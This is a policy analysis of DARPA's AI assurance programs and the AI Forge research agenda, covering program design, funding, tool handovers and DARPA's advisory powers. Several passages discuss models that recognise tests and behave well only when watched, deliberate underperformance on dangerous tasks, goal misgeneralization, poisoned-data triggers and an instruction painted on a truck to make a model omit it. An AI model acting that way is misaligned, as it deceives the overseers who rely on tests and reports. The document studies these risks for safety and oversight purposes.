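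Trust rose with similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so differences in similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the differences in trust. Preferences were clearer when people had to choose. Participants whom McVay and colleagues describe as delegators picked the matching software over the unadjusted model 85% of the time. Participants' answers to the dilemmas also predicted some of what they did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, such as the order in which they treated patients.

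The experiment shows that people would rather delegate to a system that shares their values, but it can't show that patients would do better. A medic who favors casualties from their own unit would presumably be happy with software that does the same, but casualties from other units might object. So choosing whose values to copy matters more than copying them accurately, and a similarity score doesn't help with that choice. DARPA planned to move on to mass-casualty events in the second phase but chose cybersecurity instead, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). That phase will at least show whether the method works outside medicine.

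### Building logic into the learning

CLARA, which DARPA launched in February 2026, is meant to make AI systems easier to verify by changing how engineers build them. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, the usual industry approach is to "tack" logical reasoning onto a large language model, which gives only weak assurance. CLARA's teams are supposed to combine the two much more closely. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a set of slides by program manager Benjamin Grosof (2026), gives the example of a rule against firing at a target too close to a school bus. The rule should be part of the model itself, where an engineer can read and correct it line by line.

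DeepProbLog, an existing system that Grosof cites, shows how the combination works. A neural network takes images of two handwritten digits and estimates the probability that each is a 0, a 1 and so on. A logical rule adds the digits. If the sum is wrong, the error feeds back through the rule and adjusts the network, so the network learns to read digits from examples that give only the totals. A user can follow the addition step by step, but not how the network recognizes the digits.

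Logic of this kind quickly becomes hard to compute. A complete table of probabilities for 600 statements that may each be true or false would need 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries are enough. CLARA is meant to use shortcuts like this, which are safe only when the groups really are independent. For example, smoke that hides both the bus and the target could cause errors in two judgments that the system treats as unrelated.

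The program requires an automatic proof with every answer and an error rate no worse than that of the best existing system. In the second phase, each team must combine at least two kinds of machine learning with one kind of logical reasoning, and computing time must not rise steeply as the problem grows. An independent group will set test scenarios for the teams. It is too early to judge the work, because DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to June 22, 2026, and the first phase lasts 15 months.

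As encouragement, Grosof cites a 2015 trial in which logical rules checked transactions for compliance with a US banking regulation about a thousand times faster than the mostly manual methods of the time, with about a hundredth of the false alarms. But a regulation is unusually well suited to logic because it is already a set of written rules. On a battlefield, the rule about the school bus depends on a network recognizing the bus. If the network classifies the bus as a truck, the system can produce a logically valid proof that it may fire, based on that error.

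### What carries over to large models

DARPA's technical record is best where a team could state beforehand exactly what must never happen and outsiders then tried to make it happen, as in HACMS. Few worries about large language models are that precise, and most of the methods above come from systems with much narrower jobs. TaxiNet estimates a position, which a monitor could check against another instrument. A monitor for a model that writes intelligence summaries would need to recognize a misleading paragraph and have something safe to replace it with. For actions with clear limits, such as spending money or opening a valve, the aircraft approach should work reasonably well regardless of what kind of model controls them.

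seL4's isolation of Little Bird's camera software may be the most useful part of HACMS for today's models. The engineers had proved nothing about the camera software and did not need to, because seL4 restricted what it could reach. The Department could run a language model under similarly strict limits. But AI agents are useful because they can send messages, change files and direct equipment, so their owners give them credentials. Cofer and colleagues assumed that a command with valid credentials is legitimate. Under that assumption, even a perfectly verified system would carry out an agent's harmful orders along with its good ones.

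GARD's lesson that a defense needs testing against attacks its designers did not plan for also applies to language models, although its leading example was a misread road sign. CLARA is less useful for the commercial models the Department already uses, because its approach requires building a different kind of system. The In the Moment program worked with language models and found that instructions can change which values their decisions reflect. This is helpful for a medic but also somewhat worrying, because an enemy or a careless user can write instructions too.

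AIQ is the program most directly relevant to large models, although the models named in its call for proposals are small by current standards. None of these programs was designed to detect a model that hides what it can do, and AIQ would be particularly vulnerable to one because it uses test results to predict behavior elsewhere. If a model deliberately did badly on dangerous tasks whenever it recognized a test, a theory could predict its next test score to within 5% and still be badly wrong about its abilities in use. AIQ already separates the theorists from the testers, so with fairly little extra work, the testers could train a model to conceal a skill and see whether the theorists can detect it with any of their theories.

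## How much of AI Forge is alignment research?

AI Forge comes closer to alignment than any of the programs above. Of the 15 research challenges in its first cycle, three are alignment problems in the strict sense, and six more would produce tools alignment researchers could use. The other six mainly concern security or ordinary assurance. The program funds 12-month university projects, and DARPA revises the challenges every six months. These short cycles help the program keep up with new models, but some alignment questions take longer than a year to answer. A list of research challenges also can't be used to judge how dangerous a particular system is.

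### From one sentence to 15 challenges

AI Forge began with one sentence in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The sentence, which DARPA quotes in its report on the challenges, set no budget or deadline. A month before the plan, in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon had urged the White House science office and NSF to make AI assurance and security a research priority in it.

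The plan set the three subjects but didn't specify the questions within them. DARPA worked those out at a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. On June 1 it published the resulting challenges, five in each subject.

DARPA normally distrusts committee votes, so it is odd that it chose these research questions in a way it presents as a consensus. Its description of the workshop mentions companies and government officials but no university researchers or independent alignment groups. It made sense to invite the companies because they know the most about how their own models fail. But a question that made all eight look bad would probably have been hard to get onto the list.

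DARPA then asked universities what they could contribute, allowing one response from each. Nearly 130 replied, which shows that DARPA will have plenty of teams to choose from. DARPA also took the replies as proof of urgent national demand, but they are weaker evidence of that, because universities seldom pass up new funding and replying committed them to nothing.

### How a project gets funded

A Governing Council, with DARPA in the lead and NSF as co-lead, decides which projects to fund. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, does the administration. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page from the company that runs the program's website, each cycle goes through these steps:

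1. Riverside Research sends the universities a call for proposals.
2. Each university may submit one abstract, of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day, where they present their ideas.
4. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each.
5. The teams work for 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council.

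Matthew Marge, the program manager, shares the choice of teams with another agency, so he has much less say than the manager of an ordinary DARPA program. The limit of one abstract per university could also hurt alignment more than other subjects. A university with three good alignment groups has to choose among them, and may submit an abstract from its robotics department instead. Researchers can partly get around this by joining other universities' teams, but independent laboratories can't lead a project.

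*Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of conference slides, shows what the other participants contribute and receive. The AI companies sit on a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and credits for using their models. In return they get shared intellectual property, early software, a pool of potential recruits and DARPA's help with security clearances for their facilities. Defense and intelligence agencies sit on a second board, supply problems and realistic data, and receive prototypes.

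AI Forge's cash awards are small relative to DARPA's budget. In its June request to universities, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more, with "several" awards a year. The first cycle capped each project at $1.5 million, including the university's overhead. Six projects at the cap would cost $9 million, or about 0.2% of DARPA's 2026 budget. Computing and model credits are extra, and for some projects they could be worth more than the cash.

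In the first cycle, teams use the models through the cloud. Ordinary credits let them send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is enough to study its failures. To find out what inside the model caused a decision, they need to see its internal activity, which companies rarely show to outsiders. Unless the companies offer more than ordinary credits, teams will have to do that work on openly available models and hope the results carry over to the companies' models.

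*About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes, so for now the program can be judged only by its research questions. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first cycle has closed. The company promised the next schedule for October 23 and expects a new call about every six months.

### Counting the alignment problems

No challenge in either cycle has "alignment" in its title, but DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is very close to a definition of alignment. Many alignment researchers use "control" more narrowly, for ways to stay safe even if a model has the wrong goals. DARPA's control thrust includes both alignment and control in this narrower sense. It covers making models follow their operators' intentions, limiting what AI agents can do, correcting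 them while they work, tracking where their components came from, and predicting from tests how they will behave.

The table sorts all 15 challenges by their main aim, with shortened descriptions.

| Subject | Alignment problem | Useful tool for alignment | Mainly security or assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Judging AI scientists that surpass human experts | Finding the causes of a model's decisions; automating explanations; tracing an agent's goals and plans | Explaining failures that develop over many steps |
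| Control | Keeping models to their operators' intent; tests that predict behavior in use | Containing agents; correcting agents while they work | Recording where components came from |
| Robustness | None | Resisting poisoned training data | Adaptive attackers; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; common measures of robustness |

A broader definition of alignment would include containment, because one of DARPA's reasons for containing an agent is that its learned goals may differ from what its operator wants. If the definition also included every useful tool, alignment's share would rise from a fifth to three-fifths. These are shares of the list, not of the money, which could all go to robustness if the best pitches were about robustness.

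The program's supporters see it differently. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, a website where many alignment researchers write, called it a crucial step toward getting alignment research used in government and the military. Erwin Gianchandani, the NSF official quoted at the launch, said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". Both could be right, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer in some ways and more useful.

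Some of the challenges address weaknesses in DARPA's earlier work. XAI had no direct test of whether an explanation matched what the model computed. In AI Forge's challenge on automated explanations, DARPA warns about explanations that are "fluent but unfaithful" and asks for continuous checks on them. The HACMS engineers assumed that any command with valid credentials was legitimate, but DARPA now wants containment that works even if an agent with access to a system is untrustworthy.

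### Goals that generalize wrongly

DARPA distinguishes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what people want. For example, a maintenance assistant rewarded for each repair ticket it closes may learn to close tickets without arranging repairs. In goal misgeneralization, the model does well throughout training, but what it learned fails badly in a new situation. If the assistant trained only at bases where the nearest depot always had the right parts, it might learn to order from the nearest depot. It would then get the right parts until it moved to a base where the nearest depot stocked parts for a different aircraft.

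DARPA's proposed answer relies heavily on models recognizing the limits of their competence and stopping to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. This should help when a model is uncertain about what to do, but less when it has confidently learned the wrong thing. The game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of looking for the coin had no basis for uncertainty, because running to the right had always worked. The maintenance assistant would be just as confident about its depot.

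Even a model with no uncertainty about its goal might still ask if it detected that the new base looked different from the ones in its training. But every real situation differs somehow from training, and an assistant that asked every time would be useless. Researchers would have to teach it which differences matter, and to do that they would already need a fair idea of which wrong goals it might have learned.

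### Models that notice they are being tested

DARPA's report warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test and "game" it, so that the results don't predict what they will do in real use. Alignment researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of it most of the time on some evaluations. The agency wants tests that change while running, include realistic constraints, and check for deception and drifting goals.

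A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in a share *m* of the situations it takes to be real. It suspects a test in a share *s* of actual tests and a share *u* of real uses. Then

rate of misbehavior in tests = m(1 − s)

rate of misbehavior in use = m(1 − u)

The rates of suspicion in the table are invented. *m* is set at 5%, and *u* at zero on the assumption that the model never mistakes real use for a test. The last column gives the chance that testers see no misbehavior in 300 independent runs.

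| Tests in which the model suspects a test | Misbehavior in tests | Misbehavior in use | Chance of 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 5% | About 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

In the bottom row, the testers would more likely than not find nothing wrong with a model that misbehaves once in every 20 real uses.

A model may raise the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, and may behave no differently even if it does reach that conclusion. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because a new model that identifies possible tests more often than the old one could score better without being better behaved overall.

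The formulas also suggest a goal for AI Forge's teams. If *s* and *u* are equal, the test gives the right answer however suspicious the model is. Testers therefore have to make tests and real use look equally suspicious to the model, but they don't have to fool it completely. They can check their progress by measuring how often it voices suspicion in each. This would miss any suspicion the model didn't voice, so they would also need some of the interpretability tools in DARPA's first thrust.

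### Checking work that experts can't do themselves

The last interpretability challenge is to evaluate AI systems that surpass human experts at scientific discovery. This is one version of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too difficult or too plentiful to check directly. DARPA divides the work into outputs that someone can verify, such as code, proofs and experiments, and matters of judgment, such as whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing.

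Verifiable outputs are much easier to deal with because checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it. Software can check every step of a formal proof, even one that no mathematician could have thought of. A judgment about which of ten drug candidates deserves an expensive trial is harder to check, because the trial may take years and experts may disagree about the evidence in the meantime.

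For these cases DARPA suggests structured advice from experts, help from other AI systems and automated judges, along with ways to test whether the judges are reliable. These tests are essential because a judge that learned from much the same data as the system it is judging may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would mean little. A team could measure a judge's reliability by planting known errors in scientific work and counting how many it catches, but only with errors that the team itself understands.

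Unfortunately, DARPA limits the challenge to science. A headquarters that uses a language model to write an operations order has the same difficulty, because its few remaining writers may not be able to check all the logistics. Good methods for checking AI-generated science might also work for military planning, although a plan can seldom be tested with anything like a repeatable experiment.

### What changed in the second cycle

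The second cycle has nine challenges in four groups, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The fourth group, AI assurance, is new and has two challenges. The first is to verify the scientific output of systems that exceed human expertise, which was an interpretability problem in the first cycle. The second is to maintain a defensible case for trusting a system as conditions change, which resembles the "continual assurance" that DARPA sought in its earlier program on vehicles with neural networks.

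Another new challenge is about controlling AI systems that do research and run experiments on their own. In the first cycle, a misbehaving AI scientist was only an example in the containment challenge. Marge's slides suggest why DARPA might now take the problem more seriously. They list "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI, as the highlight of two models released in February 2026. If such a system had a slightly wrong goal, it could pass the error on to its successors.

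Judging by their titles, a third of the challenges (three of nine) look like alignment problems, up from a fifth. These three cover keeping models steerable as objectives change, controlling autonomous research, and verifying work beyond human expertise.

The wording changed too. The first 15 challenges were all questions about *how* to do something, such as build a defense or make an agent's plans understandable, as if it were certainly possible. Each of the second cycle's four groups has a question that begins "Can we". A team could answer such a question with a convincing no, which in alignment would sometimes be the most valuable result.

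### What is missing

AI Forge has no challenge on how misaligned today's models are. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, begins its research agenda by asking what counts as misalignment and how much of it current systems show. It then asks what causes the failures and how they will change as models become larger and act more independently. It argues that without these answers, people will discover failures only after deployment and patch the symptoms. AI Forge starts from the needs of military users, so its teams may produce good tools for finding misalignment before anyone has measured how common it is.

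Deception gets little attention for such a serious problem. It comes up in the first cycle as something for testers to look for and as a danger of automated explanations, but no challenge is mainly about why a model would start to deceive its developers or whether training can prevent it. The closest is a suggestion that researchers trace an agent's odd behavior to a particular part of its training. The challenge on poisoned data deals with hidden triggers that an enemy plants, and DARPA notes that a tiny, fixed number of altered files can be enough. Looking for altered files would not reveal a model that became deceptive by accident, because there would be none to find.

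DARPA also says little about whose intentions should count. In its steerability challenge, it asks for evidence that a model adheres to "operator intent". But a model's developer, the commander and the soldier using it may want different things, and a perfectly steerable model would help whichever of them was steering it, even if that person wanted something illegal.

### Are 12 months enough?

Twelve months is enough time to build a test, try several methods on the same model and compare the results. Keeping projects that short also means less work is lost when one becomes outdated. Marge's slides list seven notable developments between January 2025 and February 2026, nearly all of them new models. A four-year project designed at the start of that period would have needed constant revision.

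Some of DARPA's best results took much longer than 12 months. HACMS took four and a half years. In XAI, the Oregon State team's first explanations failed to help people predict an agent's moves, and only later did the team develop a review procedure that helped people find an agent's flaws. A 12-month project would probably have ended with the first result.

A one-year project also allows less research than one might expect, because the lead researcher has to give it only a fifth of their time, and a professor who wins an award in the middle of a term can't quickly hire good people for a one-year job. The winners will tend to be groups that already have the staff and the software. That is efficient, but AI Forge will do less to bring new researchers into alignment than one might expect from its 129 institutions.

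Teams can apply again if their idea fits a challenge on the next list. If a project starts in January and new calls open in July and the following January, the team can apply in July with only six months of results, or wait until January and have a full year of results but no money while the council decides. Either way, its topic may no longer be on the list.

### Does the six-month list provide continuity?

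An ordinary program sets its questions at the start and may lose its main advocate halfway through. AI Forge's list at least requires someone to review the whole field for changes every six months. NSF's role as co-lead should also help, because it gives a second agency a reason to remember why a problem was listed.

But the list has already changed a great deal. The second cycle kept the challenges on steerable models, adaptive attackers and science beyond human expertise. It no longer has separate challenges for poisoned training data, automated explanations or the origins of components, although broader headings such as "causal accountability" may include some of that work. Researchers who spent the summer of 2026 preparing a proposal on automated explanations now have to present it as work on another topic.

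The list also depends on the program's survival. Revising it every six months makes AI Forge more adaptable than most DARPA programs, but DARPA promised the revisions only "during the program". SIGDIAL's *Keynote Speaker* (2026), a conference biography, describes Marge as the architect of AI Forge, and DARPA managers usually leave within a few years. A successor could keep the council and the portal going but care much less about models that recognize tests.

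### A research agenda is not a risk assessment

DARPA's report describes many ways AI could fail, but it doesn't rank them, estimate how likely or harmful any of them is, or name a deployed system that fails in these ways. One of its challenges is to develop methods for estimating the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, so DARPA presumably doesn't think anyone can estimate it well yet. DARPA does weigh the risk of systems that keep learning in the field, and considers them worth it, but it gives no figures.

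An assessment would have to address a specific system. It might conclude, for example, that a certain model on a classified network behaves differently when it detects signs of a test and can send orders without a second person's approval, and that the Department should remove that permission until further tests are complete. An official could act on that conclusion, but could read all 15 challenges and still not know whether to worry about the model already in use.

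Confusing the two could do harm when the list changes. Poisoned training data lost its separate challenge in the second cycle, but no evidence suggests that it became less dangerous in the meantime. DARPA may drop a topic because it has enough proposals, because companies have started to pay for the work, or because another topic seems more urgent. None of these reasons means the risk has gone down, but a busy reader could easily think it has.

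CAISSI, AI Forge's third partner, does assess particular models. Its full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its job includes unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, these evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Testers can demonstrate that a model can attack a computer network by watching it do so, but they would find it much harder to demonstrate that a model behaves well only because it has picked up signs that it is being watched.

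## What happens to the results and the experts when a program ends?

When a DARPA program ends, its funding stops, and another organization has to take over any results worth keeping. Officials call this handover "transition", and nobody has a reliable figure for how often it succeeds at DARPA. Assurance software from GARD and HACMS is still available, but the parts in the best condition had an owner before DARPA paid for work on them. Expertise is harder to hand over than software, because managers take their contacts, judgment and knowledge of unpublished failures with them when they leave. Losing that expertise matters more for AI risk than for most research, because tests of AI go out of date quickly.

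### Who takes over, and who pays?

Windham explains that DARPA creates new technology, while other parts of the Department maintain and improve the systems in use. A result therefore needs a new owner with its own money, such as a military service, another agency or a company that can sell it. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the Department used to count a handover mainly when a technology joined a formal program to buy equipment. In August 2022, three under secretaries agreed to count other routes too, including transfers to industry and other agencies (*Defense Research and Engineering*, 2026).

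One of DARPA's first handovers included staff as well as programs. When NASA took over DARPA's space programs, about half of DARPA's staff left to help form NASA or to work on military space projects in the services, according to *The DARPA Model*. Moving people along with their work is probably the surest way to keep what they know, but a university team that finishes an AI project today has no comparable agency to join.

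The defense budget process makes it hard to fund work as soon as a DARPA program ends. According to GAO, almost two years can pass between the first proposal for a project and its funding. Suppose a four-year program to detect hidden triggers in language models ends in September 2028. To have money ready that October, a military service might need to request it in late 2026, when the research is half done and nobody knows whether the detector works. If the service waits for the final results, the team could go almost two years without funding. The Department has a program to bridge such gaps, but it buys only products that have finished development, and only from small or nontraditional defense companies, so a university's research code would not qualify.

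Buyers also tend to want a more finished product than researchers are willing to pay for. GAO warned that new technology often falls into this gap, known as the "valley of death", according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015). AI assurance faces the added problem that a test gives soldiers nothing new to use. It may only give the Department a reason to delay a system, and the office that would have to pay for the test may be the one that wants the system.

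### What the auditors found

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers the 150 programs that DARPA successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO found that some of the technology had reached users but couldn't determine how much, because DARPA defined and assessed the outcomes inconsistently. The only estimates are therefore rough ones from former managers, such as Ranka's.

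The auditors also studied a random sample of 10 programs and found that the two most important factors in a successful handover were military or commercial demand and a link to a subject in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were usually apparent when the program started. Ten cases are too few to measure the effect of either factor, but the second is encouraging for AI assurance, which DARPA has funded through a series of programs.

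GAO found that DARPA treated handovers as a secondary priority. DARPA left them to program managers, gave the managers little training, and did not regularly assess their handover plans. GAO recommended that DARPA assess those plans at milestone reviews, train managers more, and share more technical data from finished programs.

The Department implemented none of the three recommendations. It replied that DARPA's director already discussed handovers throughout each program, and that tailored training suited managers with short appointments. Those answers are reasonable, and by 2018 a team reporting directly to the director was helping managers with handovers. But the Department also refused to require DARPA to put more data in public and government repositories. That refusal is harder to defend for unclassified research, because later teams need to be able to find the data to learn from it.

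The 2026 report covers the under secretary's office that supervises DARPA, not DARPA's own record. It shows that the Department still lacks good data on handovers. A group that started tracking them in February 2024 was still developing its methods in August 2025. One official estimated that the office's data cover only 70% to 80% of the services' technology projects. The office also can't order a service to pay for a technology that is ready, and officials said they had to rely on persuasion. GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the office power to certify the services' budgets.

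GAO also reports much higher handover rates for some of the Department's prototype programs, which DARPA doesn't run. They handed over 42 of 50 projects in 2023 and 11 of 14 in 2024. These programs build things military commands have already said they need, so DARPA's riskier research would probably never do as well. But in the largest of them, the services typically pay at least half the cost, which gives the future owner a stake from the start. An AI assurance program could try this by asking one of the Department's testing offices to pay a share from the program's first year.

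### Who maintains GARD's tools?

DARPA planned a handover for GARD, its program on deliberate attacks against AI. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the program in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop. Turek called the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) a natural partner because it could spread GARD's tools across the whole Department.

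Armory, GARD's platform for testing defenses, went to a CDAO program called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Two Six Technologies, which maintained the original, copied it in 2023 and reworked the copy for JATIC, according to the company's *Armory open-source strategy*. The original last changed on January 19, 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. The notes to the new version, Two Six Technologies' *armory-library*, credit both a DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC. The engineers therefore kept working on their software, with new funding in place before the DARPA funding ran out.

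Work on the new version has slowed, however. Two Six published 12 releases between August 2023 and June 2024, and piwheels' *armory-library* showed none after that as of October 2025. depscope's *armory-library*, another package listing, still gave the June 2024 version in May 2026. Engineers were changing the code as late as July 2025, but only three people had contributed in the preceding year, according to Ecosyste.ms. Two Six lets only its own staff approve changes, which makes it harder for an outsider to sabotage a security tool but means that upkeep depends on one company's contracts. The license allows anyone to copy the code and continue the work, though they would first have to learn how the code works.

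The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the library of attacks and defenses that Armory uses, is in better shape. IBM started it, gave it to the Linux Foundation and has continued to lead its development, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. A new version came out in July 2025, and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted about 27,700 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, including automated ones. JATIC also offers military testers a selection of ART's tools, according to its *Introduction to HEART*. ART probably lasted because a large company had its own reasons to maintain it.

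CDAO's *Analytic Tools* still lists JATIC as a current program, so GARD's tools formally have a home in the Department. But CDAO, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, is now under the chief technology officer, who also supervises DARPA. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline CDAO's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it helps the office work faster. Having the same boss as DARPA might at least make future handovers easier.

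### Who maintains HACMS's verified software?

The most durable software from HACMS is seL4, the small operating system core that kept hackers away from the helicopter's controls. Like ART, it existed before the DARPA program, since researchers in Australia completed its main proof in 2009, three years before HACMS began. Since 2020 the seL4 Foundation, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, has coordinated its upkeep. In 2021 Australia's national science agency stopped supporting the team that had built seL4, but members continued the work at a university and a new company.

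Maintaining seL4 takes rare skills, because engineers who change the code must also repair the proof. HACMS's component contracts survived because Assured Autonomy reused them.

A proof that a program has no memory errors stays valid as long as the code and hardware stay the same. GARD's tests become outdated even if nobody changes the code, because a defense that stopped every known attack in 2024 may fail against one invented in 2025. Armory therefore needs people to add new attacks as well as keep the old software running.

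### What leaves with a program manager

DARPA loses a manager's contacts first. GAO found a similar problem among the officials who coordinate the Department's critical technologies. Some fill gaps in their data by asking people they know, which GAO called unreliable because the answers depend on who is in an official's network at the time. A DARPA manager may know which engineer at an AI company will answer a frank question, but anyone who is given that engineer's phone number still has to earn the engineer's trust.

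Knowledge of failures is also easy to lose, because many failed experiments never become papers. A manager might learn from a team's monthly calls that its detector for hidden triggers stopped working on larger models. If the team drops the method and publishes something else, only a few people will know why. The manager will also have opinions about which teams check their results carefully and which benchmark scores mean little, and is unlikely to write all of this down.

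This kind of loss can happen in the middle of a program. DARPA's original call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, names Hava Siegelmann as manager, but according to DARPA, Bruce Draper was in charge by 2021. Some knowledge stays in the agency when managers are promoted. Turek, who managed the second half of XAI, was deputy director of the information office when he described GARD's handover in 2024.

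Turnover may lead to duplicated effort, since a new manager could fund an idea without knowing that it has already failed, but there is little direct evidence of this at DARPA. When officials complained to GAO about duplication in 2026, they meant overlapping work by the military services, which they lacked the authority to consolidate. Some repetition is also useful, because an idea that failed on the models of 2021 may work on those of 2026.

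Defenders of the DARPA model reply that the agency preserves a field by funding one program after another on the same theme. Windham cites Bonvillian and Van Atta, who call these "multigenerational programs," in which DARPA funds follow-on work after promising results and stops or changes direction after disappointing ones. GAO's finding about sustained interest and the path from HACMS to Assured Autonomy both support this argument.

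Contractors retain much of the knowledge from programs that have ended. Kitware, for example, has worked on ASIMOV, AI Quantified and In the Moment, so its engineers may know more about the three together than any current DARPA manager does. This preserves skills between programs. But a company that hopes for another contract has little reason to remind DARPA of its own failures, and it has no duty to track a model after the Department deploys it.

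### A 2024 test and a 2026 model

What ALASA's engineers learned about their volatile rocket propellant will still be true in 20 years, but a finding about an AI model may be out of date within months, because developers replace the model and the new one may behave quite differently. Successive Claude models, for example, differed quite a bit in recognizing when they were being tested.

Tools designed for one kind of AI may also be unsuitable for the next. JATIC initially focused on software that classifies images and detects objects, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). That focus was sensible and matched GARD's tools, but the Department now also uses language models widely.

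Suppose a program finishes a test in June 2024. The test has 1,000 pictures of military vehicles with stickers designed to fool image classifiers, and a system passes if it identifies at least 90% of the vehicles. The team publishes the pictures with the answers, and the program ends. In 2026 a unit wants to use a new general-purpose model that can look at pictures, write a report and send it to headquarters.

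On new pictures of the same kind, this model would identify 80% of the vehicles. But its training data happened to include 60% of the test pictures along with their answers, and it gets all of those right. Its score on the test is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 80% = 92%

The model passes, although it would fail on new pictures. The test also misses a danger that didn't exist for the systems of 2024. An enemy could paint a message on a truck telling the model to leave the truck out of its report. An ordinary image classifier can't follow instructions, so the designers had no reason to test for this.

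Someone responsible for the test would have replaced the pictures, kept the new ones private and added painted messages. This work might take only two or three people, but they would have to do it every year. Without them, the tester in 2026 may not know that the old pictures are public.

Advisers also need to remember the reasons for past decisions. For example, an adviser in 2024 might approve a model for a supply network on condition that a person confirms every order, because the model sometimes invented part numbers in tests. Two years later, a commander might ask to drop the confirmations because no wrong part has ever arrived. An adviser who remembers the original warning would ask how many wrong orders the confirmations had stopped, while a newcomer might take the clean record as evidence that the model is safe.

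### What can end and what needs a permanent keeper

| Task | Can it end with the program? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a way to detect hidden triggers | Yes | Others can use the method once the team publishes it |
| Proving a property of a fixed piece of software | Yes | The proof holds until the code or hardware changes |
| Comparing several methods on the same models | Yes, if the team publishes its data | Later researchers can repeat the comparison on new models |
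| Maintaining a test | No | New models and new attacks make it misleading |
| Recording which methods failed, and why | No | Each new program adds failures, and new managers need to find the old ones |
| Following up warnings about systems in use | No | The system and its uses change after the warning |

Different organizations can take permanent responsibility for different tasks. A company or foundation can maintain an open test, as IBM and the Linux Foundation do for ART, but only someone with access to the Department's own systems can check whether the Department acted on a warning. Even a permanent office can lose knowledge when its staff change if nobody has written down the reasons for its decisions, so it needs good records as well as a steady budget.

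## Can DARPA advise on AI risk or stop an unsafe deployment?

DARPA can tell other defense officials that an AI system looks dangerous, but it has no general duty to advise them on AI risk and no power to make them stop using a system. Its charter is about research. Other offices do have advisory or review duties, but a warning from a DARPA-funded team would have to go through several people to reach them, most of whom have no obligation to pass it on. In December 2025 Congress ordered the creation of two temporary bodies that could help, but neither law names DARPA as a member.

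### What the charter allows

DARPA's charter is Department of Defense Directive 5134.10. The 2013 version, *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)*, gives the agency "a primary responsibility of maintaining U.S. technological superiority over our adversaries". DARPA's director is supposed to pursue imaginative projects, fund revolutionary research and demonstrate things a future commander might want. The word "risk" appears only in the phrase "high-risk, high-payoff research". The charter therefore lets DARPA take technical risks but does not give it the job of assessing the risks of anyone else's equipment.

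The closest thing to a duty to warn is a reporting clause, which requires the director to keep the rest of the Department informed, "as appropriate", about significant developments "within assigned projects". If a DARPA project found that a model already in use hides its errors, that could count as a significant development. But the stated purpose of these reports is to get new technology into use early, so the drafters evidently expected them to cover promising results. The clause does not cover dangers that no DARPA project is studying.

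DARPA may also obtain reports and information that it needs for its assigned functions, which would cover data for an experiment. But if DARPA asked for a deployed model's logs to check whether the model was safe, the office running the model could reply that checking it isn't one of DARPA's functions.

The director can talk directly to the heads of other defense offices, but messages to the military services must go through the service secretaries. Anything for Congress must go through the Department's legislative affairs office or its comptroller and be consistent with the Department's legislative program. These rules are fairly ordinary for a defense agency, but they give several people a chance to soften or delay a warning. The director may use advisory committees and hire temporary experts, but only for DARPA's own work. No clause lets the director review, delay or halt another office's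 system.

Under one clause, DARPA performs any other duties that the Secretary, the deputy secretary or its supervising officials assign to it. The Secretary could therefore tell DARPA to advise on AI risk without waiting for Congress. The next Secretary could cancel the assignment just as easily, so it would hardly amount to standing advice.

The Department of Defense replaced the 2013 text with a newer version on September 22, 2017. Another revision should follow, because in January 2026 the Secretary ordered officials to bring every charter into line with the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a memo on how the Department organizes innovation. The reporting line has changed since 2013, and other wording may have too.

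The memo contains no sign of a new advisory role for DARPA. Under the memo, DARPA's job is to create and prevent "strategic surprise", and the under secretary for research and engineering must review the agency every year for its effect on "warfighting advantage". The memo is about surprises from adversaries, so it is hard to read as giving DARPA a duty to audit American systems, although a model that misleads its own operators could arguably count as a strategic surprise.

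### The under secretary and the operational testers

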